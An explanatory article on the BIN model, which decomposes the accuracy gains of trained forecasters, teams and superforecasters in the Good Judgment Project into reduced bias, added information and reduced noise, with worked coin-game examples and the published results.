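# The BIN model: how much of superforecasters' accuracy comes from less bias, more information and less noise

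## What can make one forecaster more accurate than another?

The BIN model is a statistical method for explaining why one group of forecasters is more accurate than another. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) use it to divide the gap between two groups into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgment that moves with what happens, and noise is the part that moves for unrelated reasons. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting experiment of the early 2010s. They found that the project's methods improved accuracy mostly by reducing noise, although nobody had designed them to do that.

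Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, professors at the Wharton School, launched the Good Judgment Project to compete in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament to find better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts, according to the programme's official page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*. Five research groups took part. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the Good Judgment Project won every year by a wide margin, drawing on thousands of volunteers who made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events.

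The volunteers differed from the general public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. They were 83% male and 36 years old on average. Those who answered enough questions got $150 after the first year regardless of their accuracy, which was rewarded only with status, through leaderboards.

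A typical question was whether the European Union would make Serbia an official candidate for membership by 31 December 2011. Forecasters could give a probability from 1 September and revise it as often as they liked until the question closed. The answer was no, because the European Council turned Serbia down at its meeting of 8–9 December (European Parliament, *European Council's decision not to grant EU candidate country status to Serbia*, 2011).

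Suppose a forecaster had put the chance at 30%. The Brier score, which IARPA used to judge the tournament, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This forecaster scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Someone who had said 80% would score 0.64. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Researchers then average the scores over many forecasts. The rule rewards honesty, in the sense that people who want a low average do best by reporting the probability they really believe. (Mellers and her co-authors use an older version that adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question it is exactly double.)

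### Training, teaming and tracking

During the tournament, the project randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. It also promoted its best forecasters into elite teams, so assignment to those teams was not random.

The training was a tutorial of about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to start from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases that supplies a base rate. For Serbia, the base rate might be how often earlier applicants had got candidate status within a few months. Forecasters were also taught to average the estimates when polls, models and experts disagreed, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) and neglect of base rates. The designers thought of all this advice as a way to reduce bias.

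It was less obvious whether teams would help. People who work alone make largely independent errors, which tend to cancel when their forecasts are averaged. People in a team can pool what they know, but they can also talk each other into the same mistake. The project's teams, which had up to 25 members in the first year and 15 in the second, debated on a website. Extra coaching in standards of evidence and constructive criticism was meant to help them pool knowledge without groupthink. Because the experiment compared coached teams with solitary forecasters, it can't show what team membership would have done without the coaching.

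The project also used tracking, named after the school policy of teaching children of similar ability together. After the first year it put its 60 top performers, five from each experimental condition, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. It went on selecting the top 2% every year. The aim was to see whether the 
people best at reading evidence would beat ordinary teams if they worked together. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if their first-year results had been luck. But superforecasters were chosen for their performance, so they have no proper control group. Comparing them with regular teams mixes the effect of picking good people with the effect of putting them together. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

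All three treatments were associated with better scores. Mellers and colleagues report second-year averages for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open, on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. Untrained individuals scored 0.39, trained individuals 0.36, trained teams 0.28 and superforecasters 0.19.

These numbers don't show how the errors shrank. For example, the advice to start from a base rate could lower forecasts that are habitually too high, which would reduce bias. It could prompt people to look up history they would otherwise have ignored, which would add information. Or it could give people whose forecasts used to jump around a common, steady starting point, which would reduce noise. The Brier score would improve in each case. The superforecasters' constant updating could also help in more than one way, since someone who revisits a question eight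 times may be absorbing news or may just be smoothing out their first impressions.

Research on who forecasts well has the same gap. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants over the first two years and found that the better ones tended to be more intelligent, more knowledgeable about politics and more open-minded. Any of those traits could improve accuracy by reducing bias, adding information or reducing noise. According to Satopää's INSEAD Knowledge article *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, the project's designers expected bias to be the easiest of the three to improve, but had no numbers to support this.

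### A game with two coins

Satopää and colleagues explain bias, information and noise with a game. In each round, a researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The base rate is 0.25, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about the round and makes no mistakes says 0.25 every time.

Now suppose this forecaster sees the first toss. If it is tails, two heads are impossible and the right forecast is 0. If it is heads, the right forecast is 0.5. The forecasts still average 0.25, but they now vary from round to round. This variation reflects information rather than error because it is correlated with the outcome. The information is partial because the second toss is still unknown.

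A biased forecaster might see the first toss but wrongly believe that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. They would forecast 0 after tails and 0.6 after heads, which averages 0.30. That average is too high, and it stays too high however many rounds they play.

Noise arises when the researcher reports two tosses but only one belongs to the round. The other is from an unrelated coin, and the forecaster doesn't realise it. The forecaster says 1 if both reported tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. The two real tosses and the stray one have eight equally likely combinations. The forecaster correctly says 0 in five of them, correctly says 1 in one, and is wrong in the other two. Yet the average forecast is 0.25, the same as the base rate, so the forecasts have no bias.

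The paper gives averages and variances for these players but not their Brier scores, which are simple to calculate. For example, the forecaster who always says 0.25 has a squared error of 0.5625 in the quarter of rounds that come up two heads and 0.0625 in the rest, so the expected score is 0.1875.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Expected Brier score (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
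| Sees the first toss | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, thinks heads has probability 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.130 |
| Sees the first toss, mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sees only an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Being wrong about the coin worsens the biased player's score by only 0.005, far less than seeing the first toss improves it. The noisy player in the fourth row has seen the same toss but scores worse than someone who has seen nothing and repeats the base rate. In this game, an unbiased forecaster's expected score equals the base-rate score, minus information, plus noise. Satopää and colleagues put this player's information at 0.0625 and noise at 0.125, so the expected score is 0.1875 − 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.25. A forecaster with real knowledge can therefore do worse than one with none, if the noise that comes with the knowledge is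 larger than the information.

Noise hurts accuracy more when the forecaster trusts it more. When the fourth player says 1, two heads come up only half the time, and when the same player says 0, they still come up one time in six. Replacing those forecasts with 0.5 and 1/6 would lower the expected score to about 0.167, which is better than forecasting the base rate, even though the player would have learned nothing new about the coins. The BIN model counts this overconfidence as noise, though most people would call it a bias. The model uses "bias" only for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. The project's tutorial used the word in the wider sense, which helps explain how "debiasing" training can cut noise.

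### Why one forecast is not enough

Suppose a player says 1 and the coins come up heads, then tails. A stray toss may have misled the player, which would be noise. Or the player may have seen the first head and believed that this coin never lands tails, which would be bias. A single round fits both explanations equally well. Satopää and colleagues point out that Nate Silver's 70% forecast of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 has the same problem, because nobody can rerun the election to find out whether the figure was off, or why.

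Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, make a similar point with the example of five friends at a shooting arcade who share a rifle and fire one shot each. If all five shots landed in the same spot away from the bull's-eye, you would bet on a sixth landing there too, but you would have no reason to make that bet after seeing only one stray shot.

Over a thousand rounds of the coin game, we can tell the explanations apart. The player who thinks the coin never lands tails forecasts 1 whenever the first toss is heads, so their forecasts average 0.5, but two heads come up only a quarter of the time. The player with the stray toss averages 0.25. A gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency indicates bias.

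Noise and information both make forecasts vary, so telling them apart takes a different check, which is to sort the rounds by outcome. The last two players in the table have the same average and the same score, but the player who saw a real toss gives an average forecast of 0.5 in rounds that turn out to be two heads and 1/6 in the others, which shows some knowledge of the outcome. The player who saw only the stray toss averages 0.25 in both. Disagreement between forecasters doesn't show that their forecasts are noisy, because they may have different information. If one person sees the first toss and another sees the second, and the coins land heads then tails, the first person says 0.5 and the second says 0, though neither has made an error.

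Geopolitical questions are harder to pool than coin tosses because each is a one-off, and "too high" could mean something different for each. Satopää and colleagues therefore use only yes/no questions and recode them so that "yes" always means a change from the status quo. Serbia becoming a candidate would have been a change, as would a leader's fall from power, so high forecasts on those two questions count as leaning the same way. The base rate is then the share of questions on which the status quo changed, and bias is a general tendency to expect too much change or too little. A forecaster who overestimates the chance of change on some topics and underestimates it on others can appear unbiased.

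## How does the BIN model separate bias, information and noise?

In the coin game we know exactly what each player has seen, but nobody knows what thousands of volunteers had read about Serbia or how they weighed it. The BIN model has to infer this from their forecasts and from what happened. It uses one hidden number for the event, which determines whether the event happens, and another for the forecaster, which summarizes how they read the evidence.

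### The hidden numbers

The BIN model builds on *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), which treats everything that bears on an event as a pool of tiny pieces of evidence, some for it and some against. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster sees only part of the pool but reads that part correctly, so forecasters disagree only because they have seen different evidence. The BIN model adds two possible mistakes, which are picking up signals that have nothing to do with the event and reading the evidence as a whole too high or too low.

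The model treats the total, Z*, as a normal variable (one that follows a bell curve) with a mean of μ* and a variance of 1. The mean sets the base rate, which is the chance that Z* is above zero. That chance is Φ(μ*), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. A base rate of 0.25, as in the coin game, means that μ* is about −0.67.

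Now call the forecaster's reading of the evidence Z. It is also a normal variable, and the three components describe how it relates to Z*:

- Bias: μ = E[Z] − E[Z*], the difference between their averages.
- Information: γ = Cov(Z, Z*), the covariance, or how far they move together.
- Noise: δ = Var(Z) − γ, whatever variance in Z is left over.

A forecaster with a bias of 0.4 and a true base rate of 0.25 behaves as if the base rate were Φ(−0.67 + 0.4), or about 0.39. Information runs from 0 to 1 because Z* has a variance of 1. Noise, δ, is 0 for a forecaster who makes no mistakes, because their reading is a part of Z* and so its variance equals its covariance with Z*. Noise has no upper limit. When δ is 1, the forecaster's reading contains as much irrelevant variation as there is relevant variation in the whole pool.

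The forecaster then has to turn Z into a probability. Suppose the evidence they have seen adds up to Z. The evidence they haven't seen adds up to something with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − γ, and the event happens if the two together are above zero. The probability of that is

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)).

If Z is 0.5 and γ is 0.32, the forecast is 73%. If γ is 0.60, the same Z gives a forecast of 79%, because there is less unseen evidence that could reverse it.

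The coin game measured everything in probabilities, but the BIN model uses Z, a scale with no upper or lower limit that statisticians call the probit scale. On the probability scale, bias and noise can each affect both the average forecast and the spread. Someone whose forecasts average 95% has little room to vary. And if the right answer is 95%, random error can push a forecast down a long way but up by only five points, so noise alone lowers the average and looks like bias. On the probit scale, bias changes only the average and noise changes only the spread.

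Bias and noise also look different on a calibration plot, which shows how often events happened at each stated probability. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, simulated forecasters from the model and found that bias shifts the points up or down, whereas noise rotates them. For instance, noise that makes forecasts too extreme flattens the line, because events given a 90% chance happen less often than that and events given a 10% chance happen more often.

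### What forecasters must not know

A forecaster who knew about their own errors could correct for them, by subtracting 0.4 if they read the evidence 0.4 too high and by moving their forecasts towards the base rate if their readings were noisy. In the BIN paper, Satopää and colleagues show that if this correction were perfect, the forecasts would look exactly like those of somebody with no bias, no noise and information of γ²/(γ + δ).

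For untrained individuals in the comparison with superforecasters, the estimates are γ = 0.32 and δ = 1.02. After full correction, such a person would be indistinguishable from an error-free forecaster with information of only 0.08. We couldn't tell from the data whether they had a fair amount of information but interpreted it noisily, or had very little and interpreted it without error.

The model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters are unaware of both their bias and their noise, so they apply the formula above as if μ and δ were 0. The authors argue that anyone trying to lower their Brier score would remove an error they knew of, so any error left in the final forecast must be one they didn't know about.

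I think this defence is reasonable within limits, but it changes what the estimates mean. People who half-suspect they are unreliable will make their forecasts a little less extreme, so the model will estimate less noise and less information than their private readings contained. δ is best understood as the noise that remains after any correction people make. The defence also assumes that forecasters care about their expected score rather than, say, finishing first.

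The assumption greatly affects how much noise appears to reduce accuracy. With a base rate of 0.5, no bias and γ of 0.32, a forecaster with no noise has an expected Brier score of 0.198, by my calculation from the model. With noise of 1.02, the score rises to 0.238 if they know about the noise and correct for it, and to 0.293 if they don't, so failing to correct for it accounts for more than half of the increase from 0.198 to 0.293.

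The formula for p also requires forecasters to know how much information they have, since they divide by √(1 − γ). Suppose a forecaster has information of 0.32 and no random error, but consistently exaggerates, saying 78% when the evidence supports 70% and 90% when it supports 80%. With a base rate of 0.5, the model would give this person information of about 0.44 and noise of about 0.16 (again my own calculation). The model doesn't distinguish steady overconfidence from random error, so a lower noise estimate doesn't necessarily mean that someone's forecasts are less erratic.

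### Three more assumptions

The first assumption is that Z and Z* are normally distributed. This is mainly for convenience, although there is also an argument that the sum of many small independent pieces of evidence will be close to normal as long as extreme values are rare.

The second is that forecasters within a group are interchangeable. Each group has one bias, one level of information and one level of noise, so the model can't describe a particular person. Estimating everyone separately would be difficult, partly because the estimates have to be consistent with each other. For example, two people can't each hold more than half of all the information without sharing any, and constraints like that are hard to enforce across a large group. Treating people as interchangeable also allows the model to use sparse data, in which few people answered the same questions at the same time.

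The model therefore counts lasting differences between people as noise. If half of a group always reads the evidence 0.5 too high and the other half always reads it 0.5 too low, each person is consistent and the group has no bias on average, but the disagreement adds 0.25 to the group's noise.

The third assumption is that questions are independent and share the same base rate and the same levels of bias, information and noise. Some questions can still be easier than others, because most forecasters' readings may happen to fall on the correct side of zero on one question and be scattered around zero on another. But if forecasters have opposite biases on different topics, those biases cancel out on average and again show up as noise.

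### Estimating two groups at once

We never observe Z or Z*, only forecasts and outcomes. Roughly speaking, the gap between a group's typical forecast and the base rate shows its bias, the distance between its forecasts for events that happened and events that didn't shows its information, and any further spread is noise. Satopää and colleagues estimate these with Bayesian statistics, starting from a flat prior, under which every combination of parameter values is equally likely, and using the data to work out which combinations remain plausible. The model has ten parameters: the mean μ*, a bias, information and noise level for each of the two groups, and three covariances for how similarly people read the same event within and between groups.

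The result has no neat formula, so a program called Stan draws a large sample of plausible combinations of parameter values, using a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It ran 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000 as a warm-up. The posterior probability (the probability after seeing the data) that superforecasters are less noisy than another group is the share of the remaining 2,000 draws in which their δ is lower. The model is fit to both groups together because separate estimates wouldn't account for the groups answering the same questions.

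Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have to be adjusted because they are infinite on the probit scale. The 2021 paper replaced them with 0.0001 and 0.9999, and the 2022 paper with 0.01 and 0.99. On the probit scale, a 0% forecast therefore becomes −3.7 in the 2021 paper and −2.3 in the 2022 paper. This difference could noticeably affect the measured spread in a group that often forecasts 0%.

Satopää, Salikhov and Moreno (2022) released the method as *BINtools*, a free package for the statistical language R. It can simulate data, estimate the model and split the difference in accuracy between two groups into parts due to bias, information and noise.

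### Dividing up the gain

From the estimates for both groups, the model calculates an expected Brier score for each, and the difference is the gain to explain. One way to divide this gain among bias, information and noise is to change one component at a time and measure how much the score improves, but the result depends on which component you change first.

The paper illustrates this with an extreme case in which the base rate is 0.5 and neither group is biased. The first group has no information and unlimited noise, so its forecasts jump between 0 and 1 at random, for a Brier score of 0.5. The second group has full information and no noise, and scores 0. If we give the first group full information but leave the noise, its score stays at 0.5 because its forecasts are still random. Removing the noise then accounts for the entire improvement of 0.5. If we remove the noise first, the group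 forecasts 50% every time and scores 0.25, and adding information then lowers the score to 0. So information contributes either nothing or 0.25, depending on the order.

The BIN model divides the gain among bias, information and noise using Shapley values, a rule from game theory designed for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. In the extreme case, information gets (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125 and noise gets (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. With bias included, there are six orders to average rather than two. The shares always add up to the total gain.

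We can do the same with more realistic numbers. When there is no bias and the base rate is 0.5, the paper's formula for the expected Brier score reduces to

1/4 − arcsin(γ/√(1 + δ))/π + arcsin((γ + δ)/(1 + δ))/(2π),

where arcsin is the inverse sine, in radians. The 1/4 is the score for always saying 50%. The middle term is the reward for forecasts that move with the outcome, and the last is the penalty for forecasts that move at all. Here are the scores if we start with the estimates for untrained individuals and swap in those for superforecasters. This is my own simplified calculation and not a result from the paper, whose percentages also include bias and use the estimated base rate.

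| | Information (γ) | Noise (δ) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.293 |
| Only information changed | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.259 |
| Only noise changed | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.236 |
| Superforecasters | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.193 |

If information changes first, it improves the score by 0.034 and noise then adds 0.067. If noise changes first, it adds 0.057 and information then adds 0.044. (I calculated these before rounding the scores.) On average, information contributes 0.039 and noise 0.062, or about 61% of the gain. Each change improves the score more when the other has already been made. Neither order is the right one, and averaging them is only a convention, but noise contributes more in both, with 57% of the gain when it changes first and 66% when it changes second.

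The shares can also be negative, and they don't always match the changes in the parameters. In a simulated example in the software guide on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, the second group has more information, more noise and a smaller bias than the first (0.2 instead of −0.5). The change in bias still makes the score worse, by 0.009, because the events are fairly rare. The first group's downward bias keeps its forecasts close to 0, where a given amount of noise on the probit scale barely changes the probability. Replacing it with a smaller upward bias exposes the forecasts to more of the noise. A small contribution from bias therefore doesn't show that the groups were about equally biased.

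The shares also look more precise than they are, because they are reported without the ranges of uncertainty that accompany the parameters. In the package's source code, *complete_summary* calculates the shares from the average of each parameter's plausible values.

### How this differs from calibration and resolution

Before the BIN model, forecasters could already split up the Brier score using a method Allan Murphy published in 1973. The method first groups forecasts that state the same probability, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Calibration measures how far each stated probability is from the share of events in its group that happened. Resolution, which Merkle and Hartman call discrimination, measures how widely those shares vary around the base rate. The Brier score equals the score for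 always stating the base rate, plus the calibration error, minus resolution.

Murphy's method doesn't fully separate bias, information and noise, as two players from the coin game show. The biased player saw the first toss but had the wrong odds for heads, and the noisy player saw the first toss along with an unrelated one. By my arithmetic, the biased player has a calibration error of 0.005 and a resolution of 0.0625, while the noisy player has a calibration error of 0.083 and a resolution of 0.021. Bias and much of the noise both count as calibration error, and the rest of the noise lowers resolution, so the noisy player looks less informed than the biased one even though both saw the first toss. If training made people less noisy, both of Murphy's terms could improve, and we might mistakenly conclude that they had learned something new about the world.

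For someone who only receives the forecasts, Murphy's answer may still be the useful one. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can fix calibration but can't improve resolution. Nobody can use the forecasts alone to recover everything the noisy player saw, and 0.021 is what remains after the best possible correction. The BIN model is instead meant to estimate the information the forecaster had before noise was added. That is closer to what we want to know about training or teamwork, but the estimate depends on assuming that forecasters are unaware of their errors.

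In 1982, Frank Yates proposed a split that is closer to the BIN model. It has separate terms for the gap between the average forecast and the base rate, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and excess variance. But it works on the probability scale, where bias limits how much forecasts can vary. Merkle and Hartman also note that its excess-variance term depends on the covariance, which makes that term hard to compare across forecasters.

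The older methods have one clear advantage over the BIN model. Their parts add up to the score people actually got, apart from any rounding needed to group the forecasts, while the BIN model's parts add up to the model's expected score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the BIN model to language models and found that the improvement it implied differed from the observed one by roughly one to two percentage points of the original language model's Brier score.

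## How much of the gain from training, teaming and selection came from less noise?

Satopää and colleagues ran the model on data from all four years of the tournament. They kept only yes/no questions that were open for at most 180 days, with "yes" always meaning a change from the status quo. Their main results use the forecasts people held 30 days before each question resolved. If someone hadn't updated recently, the researchers assumed their last forecast still stood. They compared six pairs of groups. Both groups in a pair answered the same set of 87 to 191 questions, and a typical question had 50 to 120 forecasts from each group. By the model's estimate, the status quo changed on about 19% of the questions.

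| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained → trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Teams: untrained → trained | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Untrained: individuals → teams | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Trained: individuals → teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
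| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
| Untrained individuals → superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

Noise reduction accounts for over 80% of the gain from training, 45% to 59% of the gain from teaming and about half of the superforecasters' advantage. The columns for bias, information and noise give each one's contribution (its Shapley value) as a percentage of the first group's modelled score. The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides the noise contribution by the sum of all three.

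The modelled scores are higher than the real ones. For untrained individuals in the last row, the paper's formula gives about 0.245, but they scored 0.19. For superforecasters it gives about 0.13, but they scored 0.08. The modelled gap between the two groups, 0.115, is close to the real gap of 0.11, so the improvement the model explains is about the right size.

Untrained individuals' forecasts contained a lot of noise that could be removed. Change happened in roughly 20% of the questions in the last comparison, so someone who answered 20% to every question would have scored about 0.16. Untrained individuals did worse than that, much like the player in the coin game who saw a real toss and still lost to the base rate. Trained teams did slightly better than 0.16, scoring 0.14, and superforecasters did far better. This is a demanding benchmark, because nobody knew the exact base rate in advance.

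### What training and teamwork changed

The contributions depend on the estimates of bias, information and noise. In all six comparisons, the posterior probability that the second group was less noisy rounds to 1.00. The evidence on bias and information is more mixed.

| Comparison | Bias (μ) | Information (γ) | Noise (δ) | Probability of less bias | Probability of more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
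| Individuals: untrained → trained | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Teams: untrained → trained | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Untrained: individuals → teams | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 1.07 → 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained: individuals → teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
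| Untrained individuals → superforecasters | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Untrained individuals had a bias of 0.46, which means they forecast as though a third of the questions would end in change, when fewer than a fifth did. Training barely reduced this bias, to 0.45, even though the tutorial told people to start from base rates. Trained individuals also had no more information than untrained ones, but their noise was lower by almost a quarter.

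Teams had less bias, more information and less noise than individuals. They were less inclined to expect change, and their extra information is what you'd expect if members shared what they found. Among trained forecasters, noise reduction accounts for 45% of the gain from teamwork. This is a smaller share than among untrained forecasters, partly because trained individuals were already less noisy and partly because teamwork improved their bias and information more.

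### Superforecasters' bias and information

Satopää writes in INSEAD Knowledge that only teaming reduced bias. This is compatible with the first table, where superforecasters have the largest contributions from bias, because he is referring to how sure we can be that bias fell, while the table shows the model's best estimate of how much the change in bias improved the score. The probability that superforecasters were less biased than untrained individuals is 0.90, but the probability that they were less biased than trained teams is only 0.73.

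Much of this doubt comes from the base rate, which the model can only estimate from 140 questions as between about 14% and 28%. Ordinary forecasters' readings averaged above the middle of that range, and superforecasters' averaged slightly below it. If the true rate were 28%, superforecasters would have underestimated change by more than untrained individuals overestimated it. Comparisons between individuals and teams don't have this problem, because both groups' readings averaged well above the middle of the range, with the teams' closer to it.

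The probabilities of 0.73 and 0.90 concern only the size of the bias, but its direction also affects the score. When change is rare and forecasts are noisy, a downward bias worsens the score less than an equally large upward one. Suppose superforecasters had a bias of −0.22, as large as the trained teams' bias of 0.22 but in the opposite direction. With superforecasters' information and noise, the paper's formula gives an expected score of about 0.15 for the upward bias and 0.13 for the downward one. So superforecasters probably did benefit from expecting less change, even if we can't be confident that they were less biased.

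Superforecasters had nearly twice as much information as untrained individuals (0.60 versus 0.32), but this difference contributed the least to their gain in accuracy. According to the formula, raising only the information of untrained individuals to the superforecasters' level would lower their expected score from 0.245 to 0.229, while reducing only their noise to that level would lower it to 0.185.

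Information's small contribution doesn't mean that superforecasters knew little more than anyone else. Most questions ended with no change, so even a poorly informed forecaster could do fairly well by predicting no change. Forecasters in the model also become more confident as their information increases. If the noise remains, they also become more confident in their mistakes, which cancels some of the benefit. Information helps more once the noise is gone, but even then it improves the score by only about 0.025.

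### The "50, 25, 25" rule

The best-known summary of these results is Satopää's "rule of thumb" in the INSEAD article, which attributes about 50% of the accuracy improvements to less noise, 25% to less bias and 25% to more information. Commoncog's *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases*, a blog post for business readers, repeats these figures as the breakdown across all three treatments.

The measured gains don't fit the rule very well. Less noise accounted for well over 50% of the gain from training, and information's share never reached 25%. Its highest share was 21%, for teamwork among trained forecasters.

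The figures do match a different calculation in the paper, of how much a group would improve if it had no bias, no noise and complete information. Across the six comparisons, noise would account for 49% to 56% of the improvement, bias for 17% to 35% and information for 15% to 27%. Satopää and colleagues round these to 50%, 25% and 25%. The INSEAD article appeared while the research was still under way, which may explain why it applies the numbers to the improvements people actually made.

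If untrained individuals lost all their noise and nothing else changed, their expected Brier score would fall from 0.245 to about 0.148, a drop of 40%. The paper implies that the score would halve, but its 50% figure for a perfect forecaster is a Shapley value, an average that includes cases where bias and missing information have already been eliminated.

### How the pattern changed over time

Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before resolution. They compared trained teams with untrained teams, trained teams with trained individuals, and superforecasters with trained teams. The total advantage shrank in all three comparisons as resolution approached.

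Less noise was always the main reason that trained teams beat untrained ones, though it helped more between days 60 and 30 than later. It also consistently accounted for almost half of the gain from teamwork. The rest came mostly from less bias early on and more from extra information later, which makes sense if there was more news to find and share as events drew closer.

Superforecasters followed a similar pattern, except that about ten days before resolution they became more biased than trained teams, which lowered their accuracy relative to those teams. Their average forecast fell below the base rate, while the trained teams' average stayed above it.

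The authors suspect that superforecasters were trying too hard to win. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance might say 0.5% instead. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier score is 0.000025 rather than 0.0025. These small reductions could add up over many questions, and the forecaster might accept the risk of a large penalty for a better chance of coming first.

There are good theoretical reasons to take this seriously. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two contestants who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report more than 90% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The paper names superforecaster status as a prize that rewards rank. It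 also quotes the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest, who modelled what rivals would submit and chose the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

But lowering a forecast from 5% to 0.5% near the end of a question would have improved a forecaster's score very little. The most it could improve the score on one question is 0.0025. Mellers and colleagues averaged scores over all the days a question was open, so doing it for only the last 10 days of a 100-day question improves the score by a tenth of that. Superforecasters beat trained teams by 0.06. The incentive would be stronger if the project ranked people by standardized scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes these scores, which divide each person's difference from the average by the spread of scores on that question, so tiny differences count for more when nearly everyone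 is close to 0%.

The paper's direct evidence is also thin. Of the events that superforecasters gave an average chance below 5% five days before resolution, 1% happened. None of the events that trained teams rated below 5% did. But the comparison had 140 questions, so 1% is only about one event. Well-calibrated forecasters would also see a 1% rate if their forecasts below 5% averaged about 1%.

A simpler explanation involves no gaming. The paper counts days back from the date when a question resolved, but forecasters often couldn't know that date. Suppose a leader has a 19% chance of falling in the next 100 days and could fall on any of them. If the leader is still in power with ten days left, the right forecast is about 2%. If the leader falls without warning, the right forecast ten days earlier was between 2% and 19%, depending on how much time was left. Over many such questions, a perfect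 forecaster would average only about 4% ten days before resolution, and would look biased when compared with the base rate of 19%.

Superforecasters would show this effect more than other forecasters because they updated their forecasts much more often. An unrevised forecast stays too high. The effect doesn't apply to every question, since an election has a fixed date, but many of the project's questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline. The same effect could also influence the bias estimates at 30 days.

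The incentives in forecasting contests don't always favour forecasts that are too low, either. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a later public platform, can reward people for reporting a much higher probability than they believe. Satopää and colleagues say they can't be sure their explanation is right. To test it, we would need to compare late forecasts by people competing for a rank with forecasts by similar people who weren't.

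### Why did noise fall?

The model estimates the amount of noise but doesn't identify where it came from. The authors suggest that the training tutorial gave people a finer sense of probability. A forecast of 95% implies odds of 19 to 1, while 90% implies only 9 to 1. Someone who understands the difference should be more consistent when turning a hunch like "very likely" into a number. The authors also suggest that starting from base rates made forecasts more stable.

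Both ideas fit the finding that training reduced noise but not bias, since a consistent starting point can still be too high. Mellers and colleagues also found that untrained forecasters were more overconfident. The BIN model counts overconfidence as noise, so part of the reduction may simply reflect trained forecasters being less overconfident.

Satopää and colleagues suggest that accountability helped reduce noise in teams. People who know their teammates can see their forecasts may be more careful, because they risk losing status if they make an extreme forecast that turns out to be wrong. Team members may also have moved towards one another's views, which has some of the same effect as averaging them. In a later study of ways to combine forecasts, Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

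The accountability explanation fits the first year less well. Team members could tell each other their forecasts, but according to Mellers and colleagues, the website didn't systematically display them. Some first-year volunteers who worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts could help to separate the explanations. They were more accurate than people who worked alone without this information and less accurate than teams. If they were also much less noisy than the other solitary forecasters, that would suggest that seeing the numbers was enough to reduce noise, without discussion or pressure from teammates. The BIN paper doesn't include them in its six comparisons.

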